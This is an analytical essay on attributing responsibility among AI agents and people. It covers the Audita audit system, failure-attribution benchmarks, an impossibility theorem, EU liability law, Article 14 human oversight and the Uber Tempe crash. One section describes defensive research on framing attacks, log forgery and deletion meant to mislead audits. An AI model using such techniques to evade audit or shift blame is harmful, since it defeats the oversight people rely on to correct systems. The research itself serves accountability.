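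A company that wanted to divide a repair bill would need a different formula. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses the Shapley value, a game theory method that divides a joint result according to what each party adds to it. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars meet at a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. The first car would have had an 80% chance of stopping had it braked, and the second a 40% chance. Even if both had braked, there would have been a 12% chance that neither stopped, so the formula divides only the remaining 0.88. The first car gets 0.64 and the second 0.24, so anyone who adopts the formula has to accept that the party better able to avoid a crash should bear more of the responsibility for not trying.

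Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their "degree of responsibility". They deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions, which they think moral questions require. They also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected their action to have, given their beliefs beforehand. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but none of them knows which, the marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

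Calculating blame requires choosing whose beliefs to use. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's fatal side effect has no blame by their own beliefs, but a great deal by the beliefs of someone who had read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. As Chockler and Halpern observe, a lawyer would have to persuade the court to use the second set of beliefs. Audita avoids this problem by using the degree of responsibility without the degree of blame, and by relying on written duties to separate the guilty from the unlucky.

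### From a message to a verdict

Engineers mostly keep logs to help them fix faults, and such logs often cannot prove who wrote an entry, when they wrote it, or whether anyone has deleted other entries. Under Du and Chen's scheme, every message therefore contains its author's name, its content, a list of the earlier messages it responds to, its intended effect, and a digital signature. At regular intervals, the system computes a short fingerprint of all recent messages and publishes it. If anyone later alters a message, the record will no longer match the fingerprint.

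The operator states what counts as a bad outcome in terms a computer can check, such as a robot coming within half a metre of a person or a batch of products failing its quality test. When such an outcome occurs, Audita takes four steps:

1. It collects every verified message that is linked to the outcome by a chain of citations.
2. It discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. If a supervisor stopped a robot before a dangerous order took effect, that order did not cause a later collision.
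3. It looks for the smallest sets of messages whose removal would have prevented the outcome. A party's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the number of messages in the set, plus any facts that Audita had to hold fixed. If a party's messages appear in several sets, the highest degree counts.
4. It runs the episode again without the suspected cause. If the risk of the bad outcome doesn't fall by a margin chosen in advance, Audita does not report the cause.

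For example, suppose two planners each order a robot to move too fast, and either order alone would have caused the accident. Only removing both orders prevents it, so each planner has a degree of 1/2. A failure to act can also be a cause. If a rule required a supervisor to send a halt order and the supervisor didn't, Audita treats the missing order as an event.

The final verdict has four parts, which Du and Chen take from the law of negligence. For each party, it lists the duties that applied, any breach of them, the party's degree of causal responsibility, and the harm that resulted. Under Audita, a party is culpable only if it breached a duty and helped to cause the outcome.

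Separating breach from causation is useful because either can occur alone, and a program that names a single culprit cannot report either case correctly. Suppose a sensor detects a person near a robot, but the supervisor fails to halt the robot, which then carries out an ordinary order and comes dangerously close to the person. The order and the missing halt each have a degree of 1, but only the supervisor has breached a duty. In another case, a planner skips a required review and issues a dangerous order, but a lock on the robot blocks it. If a different order then causes an accident, the planner has breached a duty without causing the accident.

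### How well it works

Earlier programs mostly asked a language model to read a log and name the agent at fault. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on 184 failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together. The language model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly split it in two and kept the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for finding the decisive step.

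Newer programs do better. The one in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how errors spread from one step to the next. On the two parts of the same benchmark, it identified the right agent in 74% and 67% of cases, and the right step in 33% and 50%.

The benchmark's correct answers involve some judgement. If correcting any one of several mistakes would have saved the task, Zhang and colleagues hold the earliest responsible. Their three expert annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases, and Zhang and colleagues admit that the severity of a mistake can be subjective. Liao and colleagues' program breaks ties using principles that distinguish whoever introduced an error from those who only passed it on or acted on it. Engineers may need such principles to decide what to repair, but a court might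 reasonably blame an agent that carried out an obviously bad plan.

Du and Chen tested Audita in two settings. In one, a team of language models solved mathematics problems. A planner assigned the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them and a verifier checked the result. The researchers introduced some of the faults themselves. The other was a simulated factory with accidents based largely on 42 public records of real robot accidents. They measured each method's error as the total difference between the degrees of responsibility it reported and the correct ones.

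| Method | Error, mathematics team | Average error, simulated factory |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Removing one message at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |

A version of Audita had no access to the correct answers to the mathematics problems and assessed the agents only by whether they had followed their duties. It did slightly better still, with an error of 0.159.

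These results are less impressive than they look. In the mathematics test, the correct degrees of responsibility already take duties into account, so a method that ignores duties is bound to do badly. Without duties, Audita did no better than removing one message at a time. In the factory, separate software calculated the correct degrees from the same definition of responsibility that Audita uses, so the perfect score shows that Audita applies the definition correctly, but not that the definition is good.

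A better argument for Audita comes from 300 simulated accidents that nobody had caused. Audita blamed no one in any of them, whereas the language model named a culprit every time, even when its instructions offered "NONE" as an answer. The model, Qwen2.5-72B, dates from 2024, and newer ones may make this mistake less often. In another 74 accidents, a robot struck a worker during maintenance because one party had failed to send a required order to halt. Audita correctly blamed that party. The language model blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs, depending on the method, unless the researchers listed the party at fault as a suspect.

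Audita loses its advantage when nobody can rerun the episode. On Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of fixed logs, a simplified version of Audita identified the right agent 41% of the time and the right step 32% of the time. The same language model, used as a judge, scored between 41% and 51% for agents and between 26% and 34% for steps.

### What a signature can prove

Signatures make it much harder to frame someone by altering the record. Du and Chen added the same forged messages to a signed record and to an unsigned copy. Audita ignored the forgeries in the signed record, but the forgeries in the unsigned copy caused it to blame an innocent party in all 450 trials.

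Nobody can prevent deletion, but Audita can detect it from the published fingerprints. Suppose two planners each gave an order that was enough to cause an accident, and someone deletes one of the orders. Based on the remaining records, the other planner's degree of responsibility could be 1/2, if the missing message was such an order, or 1, if it wasn't. Audita reports the whole range and names the author of the missing message.

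One of the three assumptions behind Du and Chen's guarantees is that engineers can rerun the system exactly, with the same models, settings and random numbers. If an outside company hosts the models, engineers may have to repeat the episode many times and settle for a statistical estimate. They cannot rerun a person's decision at all. In the server case, they can easily establish that the server would have stayed online without the analyst's click, but it is much harder to establish whether the analyst would have disconnected it without the tool's recommendation, because that depends on what a tired person would have done.

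Audita also assumes that the parties influence one another only through recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination off the record, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible, although Audita still never assigned anyone too much. Much of what mattered in the server case might also be off the record. The manager may have written the rota months earlier, and a salesperson may have played down the rate of false alarms over lunch.

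The remaining assumption is that nobody steals a signing key. If a colleague approves the disconnection from the analyst's unlocked computer, the record will show that the analyst approved it.

### Framing someone who followed the rules

Du and Chen also show that a dishonest party can make an innocent one a real cause of harm without forging anything. Suppose a malicious contractor installs a script that disconnects the order server as soon as the analyst files a routine status report. The analyst files the report and the server goes offline. The outage would not have happened without the report, so the analyst's degree of responsibility is 1, and rerunning the episode would confirm it.

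A subtler method is to remove a second cause. In one of Du and Chen's simulations, the attacker is supposed to send a robot through a corridor, where there would be a collision whatever anyone else did. The attacker sends the robot elsewhere instead. A collision still happens because another party is driving too fast, but now it would not have happened without the victim's order, which was proper, and the attacker is not a cause of it.

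Du and Chen tried the two methods in 600 simulated incidents. The victim's degree of responsibility rose to 1 in every case, and every message passed verification. Audita never found the victim culpable, because the victim had not breached a duty. It also identified the attacker by comparing what the attacker did with what an agent following a declared policy would have done in its place. Du and Chen accept that a different policy could lead to a different finding.

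The attacks are a strong reason not to base blame on causation alone. But the guarantee that Audita will never find a rule-following party culpable is not very surprising, because Du and Chen define culpability as requiring a breach. They acknowledge that the guarantee follows from how they built the system.

Du and Chen also prove that a test that looks only at the record cannot both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch everyone whose mistake caused harm. A solver in the mathematics team could belong to both groups if it followed every rule and reasoned consistently but still got a wrong answer that caused harm. Du and Chen choose to clear the solver, as the law of negligence would. A legislator who preferred strict liability, as in the English pollution offence described earlier, would hold the solver liable. Kiener would probably say that the solver's operator still owes the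 victims an answer. Either the legislator or Kiener could use Audita's verdict, because it reports causation separately from breach.

### Who writes the duties

Audita takes its duties from a register that people have to fill in, so the same record of the server case could lead to different verdicts. If the register requires analysts to check the backup schedule before approving a disconnection, the analyst is culpable. If it requires engineers to announce new backup jobs, the engineer is culpable, and the missing announcement becomes a cause that Audita can grade. If it contains neither duty, Audita may find nobody culpable. When Du and Chen changed the standard of duty in their tests but not the causal facts, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that every verdict should come with the standard it used.

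The register can hold only duties that a computer can check using the party's own messages, any required messages the party failed to send, and the messages it had received. A rule about checking the backup schedule qualifies if the check leaves a message behind, but a rule that analysts should use good judgement does not. Du and Chen allow a "reasonable-agent" standard alongside the written specification, but someone has to turn it into a test that a computer can run. An analyst's tiredness could count as an excuse only if someone had recorded it and written a rule about it.

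Audita also doesn't check whether a duty is fair. Suppose the register requires the night analyst to examine every alert carefully, which no analyst has time to do. Audita would correctly report that the analyst breached this duty, and if the breach made a difference to the outage, it would classify the analyst as culpable. The signatures and the repeated run would make this finding look more authoritative without justifying the duty.

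Who is found responsible also depends on how the operator defines the bad outcome. If it is "the order server is offline for more than ten minutes", the inquiry ends with whoever disconnected the server. If it is "a clinic's urgent delivery is late", the inquiry may also reach a dispatcher who could have sent the order by phone. Audita cannot assess harms that build up slowly, such as the gradual exhaustion of the night staff, because it needs a moment at which the bad outcome becomes true.

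Du and Chen claim that Audita turns the question of blame "from an argument about logs into a calculation over evidence". They also say that its verdict is an input to human and legal judgement and does not apportion legal liability. The two statements are compatible if the first covers only questions that can be settled from the record, such as whether a message is genuine, whether an order took effect, and whether the accident would have happened without the order. Companies may spend years in court over such questions, so settling them quickly would be a considerable achievement.

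The parties would then argue about who should do what when they write the register. The advantage is that they must agree on their duties before they know who will need a defence. But the most powerful party may get the register it wants. A security company with good lawyers could give its own software hardly any duties, and the night analyst might never see the list. A court would be enforcing those terms if it treated Audita's verdict as final, but it could instead treat the verdict as evidence and ask whether the analyst had any real chance to do what the register required.

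## A theorem that no assignment can meet four conditions

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) argue in *The Accountability Horizon* that for some groups of people and AI systems, no division of responsibility exists that everyone would accept. They list four conditions that a legitimate division should meet, and offer a proof that no division can meet them all once the AI systems are autonomous enough. They compare their result to Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting system can satisfy a short list of fairness conditions. If they are right, a company with such a group that disliked Audita's verdicts could keep rewriting its register of duties and never find an acceptable division.

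Engineers already face a practical version of this problem. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a group of AI agents can behave in ways that no single agent does, so there may be no single fault to find. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes systems in which one agent directs the others but sees little of their reasoning, while the others act without knowing the wider context.

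### The four conditions

Tibebu and Shemtaga divide responsibility for an outcome into shares between 0 and 1, which they give to people and machines alike. The shares must meet these conditions:

1. Everyone who has a share helped to cause the outcome.
2. Nobody's share is larger than their foresight of the outcome.
3. At least one member of the group has a share above some fixed minimum.
4. The shares add up to 1.

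A member's foresight is the probability of the outcome, given what the member did and what they knew at the time. If the night analyst had reason to put the chance of a needless outage at 30%, the analyst's share could be at most 0.3.

The theorem applies only to groups that contain a feedback loop between at least one person and one machine. If the security tool learns from the analyst's clicks, for example, the two form such a loop. The theorem does not cover Matthias's self-steering Mars vehicle, because the vehicle learned from the terrain and not from people.

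Tibebu and Shemtaga also assume that each machine does what its human supervisor would want part of the time, and otherwise follows its own policy, using information the supervisor cannot see. They measure a machine's autonomy by multiplying two fractions. The first is how often it does something its supervisor would be unlikely to choose. The second is how much of the uncertainty about its beliefs remains once the supervisor's beliefs are known. The autonomy of a loop, written Λ, is that of its least autonomous machine.

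The theorem also requires that the feedback settle into a single stable state, and that a member have some foresight of an outcome if and only if they have some effect on it.

### The proof

The proof starts from a lemma that no member of the loop has foresight greater than 1 − Λ. By the second condition, nobody's share can then exceed 1 − Λ either. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so by the first condition nobody else can have a share in them. If the loop has n members, their shares therefore add up to at most n(1 − Λ). The fourth condition requires a total of 1, which is impossible if

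n(1 − Λ) < 1, or equivalently Λ > 1 − 1/n

Suppose a loop has four members and an autonomy of 0.8, which is above the threshold of 0.75. Each member can have a share of at most 0.2, so the four can cover at most 0.8 of the responsibility, and at least 0.2 cannot go to anyone.

This does not depend on the third condition. If the shares of four members did add up to 1, at least one would have to be 0.25 or more, so the third condition matters only when the minimum is above 0.25.

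Under the formula, a loop of four with an autonomy of 0.8 is above the threshold, but a loop of five is not, because five shares of 0.2 add up to 1. A company could apparently escape the theorem by adding a person to the loop, which is odd because an extra person usually makes it harder to work out who should be held responsible.

Machines also receive shares, which affects how much responsibility counts as missing. If the loop of four consists of one person and three programs, the person can have at most 0.2 and the programs at most 0.6 between them. If software can share only causal responsibility, as Porter and colleagues hold, then for blame or compensation the missing share is 0.8 rather than 0.2.

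### Problems with the proof

The arithmetic is correct, but it starts from a false lemma. Suppose a machine tosses a coin, which nobody else can see, to decide between disconnecting a server and shutting it down. Its supervisor would never choose either. The machine's autonomy is 1, so the lemma implies that everyone's foresight of a shutdown is 0. But anyone who knows how the machine works will put the chance of a shutdown at 1/2, and will be certain that the server is about to go offline.

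The lemma wrongly equates being unable to predict an event with thinking it improbable. However little people know about a machine, they should assign a probability of about a half to an outcome that happens half the time. In an appendix, Tibebu and Shemtaga derive a related limit on foresight that includes how often the outcome normally happens, but the limit they use in the theorem omits this term.

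When a harm is unlikely, the second condition can make it impossible to assign full responsibility, even without a machine. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger, and the stranger dies. The gunman knew the chance of this was 1/6, so his share of the responsibility can be at most 1/6. Nobody else caused the death, so the shares cannot add up to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that a satisfactory division always exists when there is no feedback loop, or when autonomy is below the threshold. Their proof of the second claim assumes that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1, which is often false for accidents.

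They base the second condition partly on a principle in negligence law that defendants pay in proportion to the probability that they caused the harm. But that probability differs from the chance, before any harm occurs, that an action will cause it. A factory's fumes might give each neighbour only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disease and still be the likely cause of most cases in the neighbourhood.

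The proof also gives people outside the loop a share of 0, even when they affected the outcome. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that outsiders have no effect because they cannot change how the loop's members respond to one another, but outsiders can change what the members respond to. The engineer who scheduled the backup job was outside the loop of tool and analyst, yet without that job there would have been no alert. Larry Medsker and Sumit Virmani describe a similar problem in an AIhub article, where they warn that explaining a failure by a system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from the people who trained it, set its permissions and chose to deploy it.

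### What the simulations add

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 simulated groups, each with five people and five machines. They chose the machines' autonomy and the connections between members at random, then calculated how much responsibility was left over. It was zero in every group below the threshold and positive in every group above it that contained a loop.

The program calculated the leftover responsibility as 1 − n(1 − Λ), which is positive exactly when Λ is above 1 − 1/n, so only a bug could have produced a different result. The leftover amount averaged 0.28 in densely connected groups and 0.11 in sparse ones, because dense networks contain shorter loops, which have lower thresholds. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the simulations check only whether the model is consistent with itself.

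In a separate simulation of highly autonomous machines, between 6.9% and 27.2% of groups were above the threshold, depending on the minimum share that the third condition required. These percentages reflect the random numbers the researchers chose to draw, so they do not show how many real organisations are above the threshold.

There may be few such machines. A machine can have an autonomy of 0.8 only if at least 80% of its actions are ones its supervisor would be unlikely to choose, and most companies would switch off such a machine. A tool that disconnected computers without asking anyone would have an autonomy of 0 if it always did what the analyst would have done.

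Tibebu and Shemtaga's own examples fall below the autonomy threshold of 0.667. They introduce the problem with a hospital system that reallocates ventilators against the physicians' protocol, leaving nobody clearly accountable when a patient dies. In their worked version, which uses invented figures, a physician and two programs form a loop with an autonomy of only 0.175, and the program that allocates resources isn't part of that loop. A trading firm comes closer, with an autonomy of 0.621.

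### Dropping foreseeability: strict liability

If four parties accept a limit of 0.2 each despite these problems, they can cover the whole outcome only by changing one of the conditions. Several possible changes already exist in law.

Strict liability drops the second condition. Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), an injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. As corrected by the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), it covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

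Under the directive, a manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect arose after the sale, but not if it came from software still within its control, such as an update or a learning algorithm. The maker of a learning machine may therefore have to pay for behaviour it could not have predicted in detail.

Foresight still matters, however, because manufacturers are not liable if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. Member states may remove this defence for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it. One country could therefore make the manufacturer pay for an undiscoverable defect while another left the loss with the victim, even if the same people had caused and foreseen the same things in both.

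In English law, strict liability generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) reports that the Law Commission has proposed extending strict liability to software.

Engineers can supply much of the evidence in such cases. Under the directive, if a product cannot keep the logs that the law requires, the court presumes that it was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. But a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are "entitled to expect", and logs cannot show how much safety that is.

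The online shop could not use the directive to get compensation for its lost orders, because only individuals can claim and financial loss alone is not enough. A patient injured by the late delivery might have a claim against the tool's maker, but would have to show that the tool was defective, and not just imperfect, when it mistook a backup job for an attack.

### Dropping completeness: accepting a gap

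The parties could instead leave the last 0.2 unassigned. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider weakening the fourth condition so that the shares must add up to at least some fraction γ. The threshold then becomes 1 − γ/n. With four members and γ = 0.8, it rises from 0.75 to 0.8, so the shares in the example would just be enough. Tibebu and Shemtaga regard unassigned responsibility as a failure of governance, but concede that the choice of γ is "normative, not mathematical".

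A gap in responsibility is easier to accept than they suggest. If lightning and a badly maintained roof together cause a fire, few people would insist on dividing all the responsibility among human beings. Victims can still get help when there is a gap. The European Union's directive allows member states to compensate them from a special fund when nobody is liable, preferably without using public revenue. Those who pay into the fund don't accept any responsibility for the accident by doing so.

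### Dropping causation: naming someone else

Dropping only the first condition changes nothing in this model. Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that people with no effect on an outcome also have no foresight of it, so the second condition would still give them a share of 0. That assumption is unrealistic, since an auditor whose warnings everyone ignored may have foreseen the accident.

If the parties drop both conditions, they can give the missing 0.2 to anyone. The law does something similar through vicarious liability, which makes uninvolved employers pay for their employees' negligence. But the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts whose conclusions SCL summarises, holds that nobody in England can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does, because the system has no legal duties to breach.

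A company could also name an employee as the system's overseer and hold that person responsible for whatever was left over. All the responsibility would then be assigned, but this might create a moral crumple zone, in which a person is blamed for failures they had little control over. A night analyst can't insure against that liability or raise prices to cover it, as an employer can.

### Joint liability: changing what a share is

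Joint and several liability lets a victim claim the full loss from any one liable party. Suppose a heart monitor contains a defective program from another company, and a patient suffers €50,000 of harm. Under the directive, the patient can claim the full amount from either the monitor's manufacturer or the software company. Whichever pays can then try to recover some of it from the other.

Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint liability in support of their fourth condition because it leaves no part of the loss unassigned. But under joint liability each company owes the patient the whole sum, even though the patient receives the money only once. The two companies' shares therefore add up to 2, and the theorem's arithmetic no longer applies.

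Some philosophers think moral responsibility works in the same way. If two poachers independently shoot an elephant and either bullet would have killed it, the presence of one poacher does not halve the other's responsibility. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1 either. On such views, the fourth condition is mistaken because responsibility is not a fixed quantity that people have to divide.

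The companies still have to divide the €50,000, so joint liability postpones the dispute about shares and keeps the patient out of it. If one company goes bankrupt, the other bears the whole cost. As an exception to the right of recovery, the directive lets a small software company agree in advance that the manufacturer will not seek the money back, which protects new firms at the expense of larger ones.

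Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest giving shares to groups as well as individuals. For example, each of the loop's four members might have a share of 0.2, with the remaining 0.2 going to the loop as a whole. Somebody would still have to answer or pay on the loop's behalf, since it can't do so itself.

### Keeping the conditions and changing the machine

The parties could also keep all four conditions and make the machines less autonomous. Tibebu and Shemtaga stress that no audit or explanation can solve the problem while autonomy stays the same. But by their definition, software that reveals its beliefs to its supervisor is less autonomous, so engineers may be able to help. Engineers could also break the loop, for example by preventing the security tool from learning from analysts' clicks until someone has reviewed them. The tool would then be slower to learn that backup jobs are harmless, and the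 company would have to decide whether a clearer division of responsibility was worth the extra false alarms.

### Blame and compensation

Most of the conflict comes from applying all four conditions to a single set of shares. The second condition is plausible for blame, because it seems unfair to blame people for what they could not have foreseen. The fourth is plausible for compensation, because a victim's loss is a definite sum and somebody always bears all of it, even if that is the victim. If blame and compensation are shared out separately, compensation can cover the whole loss even when the blame adds up to very little.

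Separating the two doesn't satisfy everyone. A bereaved family may want someone to blame, and a manufacturer may think it unfair to pay for a defect that no one could have discovered. The theorem can't settle either complaint. At most, a corrected version could show the four parties that their conditions conflict and how much responsibility is left over. They or a legislator would still have to decide whether to charge the missing 0.2 to the manufacturer, leave it with the victim or replace the machine.

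## Naming a human overseer by law: Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Legislators can also decide, before a machine harms anyone, who should control it. The European Union has done so in its AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of an online guide to the Act, gives the current wording of the rule on human oversight. Companies must design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

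Software that ranks job applicants is a typical high-risk system. The security tool in the server case probably isn't one, so hiring makes a better example.

### What the provider and the deployer must do

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must supply a system that enables its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

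- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output, a tendency known as automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

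The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. The vendor of a hiring tool might add a button that restores a rejected application and instruct employers to have a recruiter review a sample of rejections every week.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, normally keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that following those instructions endangers people's health, safety or rights. An employer that assigned oversight to an intern who wasn't allowed to change the ranking would break the rule about authority, however good the software was.

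Both articles place duties on the provider and the deployer, and neither makes the overseer personally liable for harm. They give the recruiter the authority to reject the software's ranking, but they do not make the recruiter pay or take the blame if the ranking turns out to be discriminatory.

Nobody has to comply with these rules yet. They were due to take effect for hiring tools on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them a few weeks before that date. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to hiring tools and other systems that the Act lists by use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Older systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore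 buy a ranking tool in November 2027 and use it for years without having to name an overseer under the Act.

### A value judgment with technical conditions

Lawmakers decided that people should be able to overrule machines that affect health, safety and rights. This was a normative judgment that they could not have reached by testing, for example, hiring software. They also set conditions to make this power real, because ought implies can, and appointing an overseer who could neither understand the system nor stop it would be pointless.

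Engineers can test many of these conditions. They can time how long the system takes to halt, or plant faulty rankings and count how many a trained recruiter notices. As with the night analyst's staged alarms, someone still has to decide how many is enough. Article 14 sets no threshold, but requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

Technical standards may set some numerical requirements. If a system conforms to an official European standard, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested such standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. The delay was one reason for postponing the rules.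 A committee might eventually require that overseers catch 90% of planted errors. Engineers could then measure compliance, but the committee would have decided how many errors, such as discriminatory rejections, people should tolerate.

Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a system that identifies people remotely, for example from their faces, before a deployer acts on it. Lawmakers exempted policing, migration, border control and asylum where European or national law considers this requirement disproportionate. A test could measure how many false matches the second person catches. Whether that benefit justifies the extra staff and delay at a border is a political question, and people whom the software wrongly identifies may answer it differently from the border agency.

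A company also can't necessarily avoid the rules by having someone sign off on the software's decisions. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidance, whether a system is high-risk depends on how much it actually influences employment decisions. A hiring tool may therefore qualify even if a person formally makes every final decision.

### Whether overseers catch mistakes

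The main criticism of such laws is that people are bad at the oversight the laws require of them. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about controversial American risk assessments in criminal justice and child protection. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI. Washington State allows agencies to use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

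Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that the vast majority of the evidence suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies ask. Green also argues that the policies make matters worse, because an agency that could not otherwise justify a faulty algorithm can adopt it by promising that an official will check the results. If the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

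Human checking of AI suggestions can fail badly, as a 2023 experiment showed. The radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%. Experience helped, which supports the law's demand for competent overseers, but even the most experienced got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong.

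People can also fail by trusting a machine too little. In Douer and Meyer's factory experiment, weak inspectors with a strong system would have done better if they had copied it. A warning about automation bias might have made their performance worse. An overseer who rightly follows a much better system will have only a small causal share in its decisions, so regulators need to judge oversight by whether people overrule the machine in the right cases, not by how often they overrule it.

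The evidence shows that appointing an overseer is not a safeguard in itself, though someone might still be able to do the job with better tools, more time or different training. Green accepts that human oversight may sometimes work, but wants agencies to prove it beforehand. An agency would have to write a report explaining why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the proposed overseers can do their job and that the algorithm improves their decisions. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the report.

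Green's proposal is more demanding than Article 14, which requires effective oversight without specifying what evidence would prove it. The proposal also makes the normative decision visible, because citizens or their representatives would have to approve an algorithm knowing how often its overseers miss errors. But it is meant for governments, and a private employer has no obvious equivalent of a public vote. Job applicants would have little say in how many errors the employer accepted.

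### The moral crumple zone and the Tempe crash

An official who takes the blame for an algorithm they barely control is a moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) discusses the idea, drawing on a study of several well-known accidents with automated systems and their media coverage. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, a car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest operator. This can happen by accident or by design.

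Elaine Herzberg's death, mentioned earlier, is a useful test of the idea. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's reconstruction, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay to stop the car from braking for false alarms. The software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled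 Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

Vasquez had been looking down at a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact. They gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also found that Uber had assessed the risks poorly, supervised its drivers badly and done too little to prevent them from growing complacent. Some months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

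In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge imposed three years of supervised probation.

The crash fits Elish's description only in part. Vasquez had working brakes, a clear duty to watch the road and probably enough time to act, which is more control than the term usually implies. But only Vasquez faced criminal charges, although Uber's managers had chosen the delay, the size of the crew and the level of supervision. The investigators timed the events to a fraction of a second and recorded what both the driver and the company did wrong. Prosecutors and a grand jury still had to decide whom to charge, under criminal law that more readily treats a distracted driver as an offender than a company with poor safety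 practices.

Article 14 did not exist in 2018, but its conditions show how an overseer can have formal powers and still be ineffective. Vasquez could override the software and stop the car at any moment, but it is hard to keep paying attention while watching a machine drive well for hours, and an alert 0.2 seconds before a crash is useless. A second crew member might have counted as the "necessary support" that Article 26 now requires.

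Companies could also meet the legal conditions without helping anyone. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drone swarms for disaster response, describes how oversight requirements turn into dashboard prompts and thresholds for an operator to confirm. The operator may remain formally responsible but lose any practical chance to interrupt or disagree. A hiring tool that displays "Beware of automation bias" above every ranking might satisfy a careless auditor. Longo recommends making accountability explicit for each role, since operators otherwise tend to get the blame. This would help only if the roles included the managers who decide how many rankings a recruiter must check in an hour.

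### Reasons for the system's advice

Some philosophers reply that oversight fails because overseers don't know why a system recommends what it does. Baum, Mantel and colleagues argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that a person in the loop often can't be responsible for a decision unless the system explains its advice.

In their example, a personnel manager called Herbert uses a ranking tool accredited by a trustworthy body. The tool is biased against Black women, and on its advice Herbert rejects a Black applicant called April. He knows that he is rejecting her but has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her. Since responsibility requires knowing what one is doing, he is responsible for the rejection but not for the discrimination.

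If the tool revealed that it had relied on April's university, hobbies and postcode, Herbert might notice that the university was historically Black and the neighbourhood mostly Black. He could then compare her with similar candidates. The explanation could lead him to suspect discrimination, though it wouldn't prove it.

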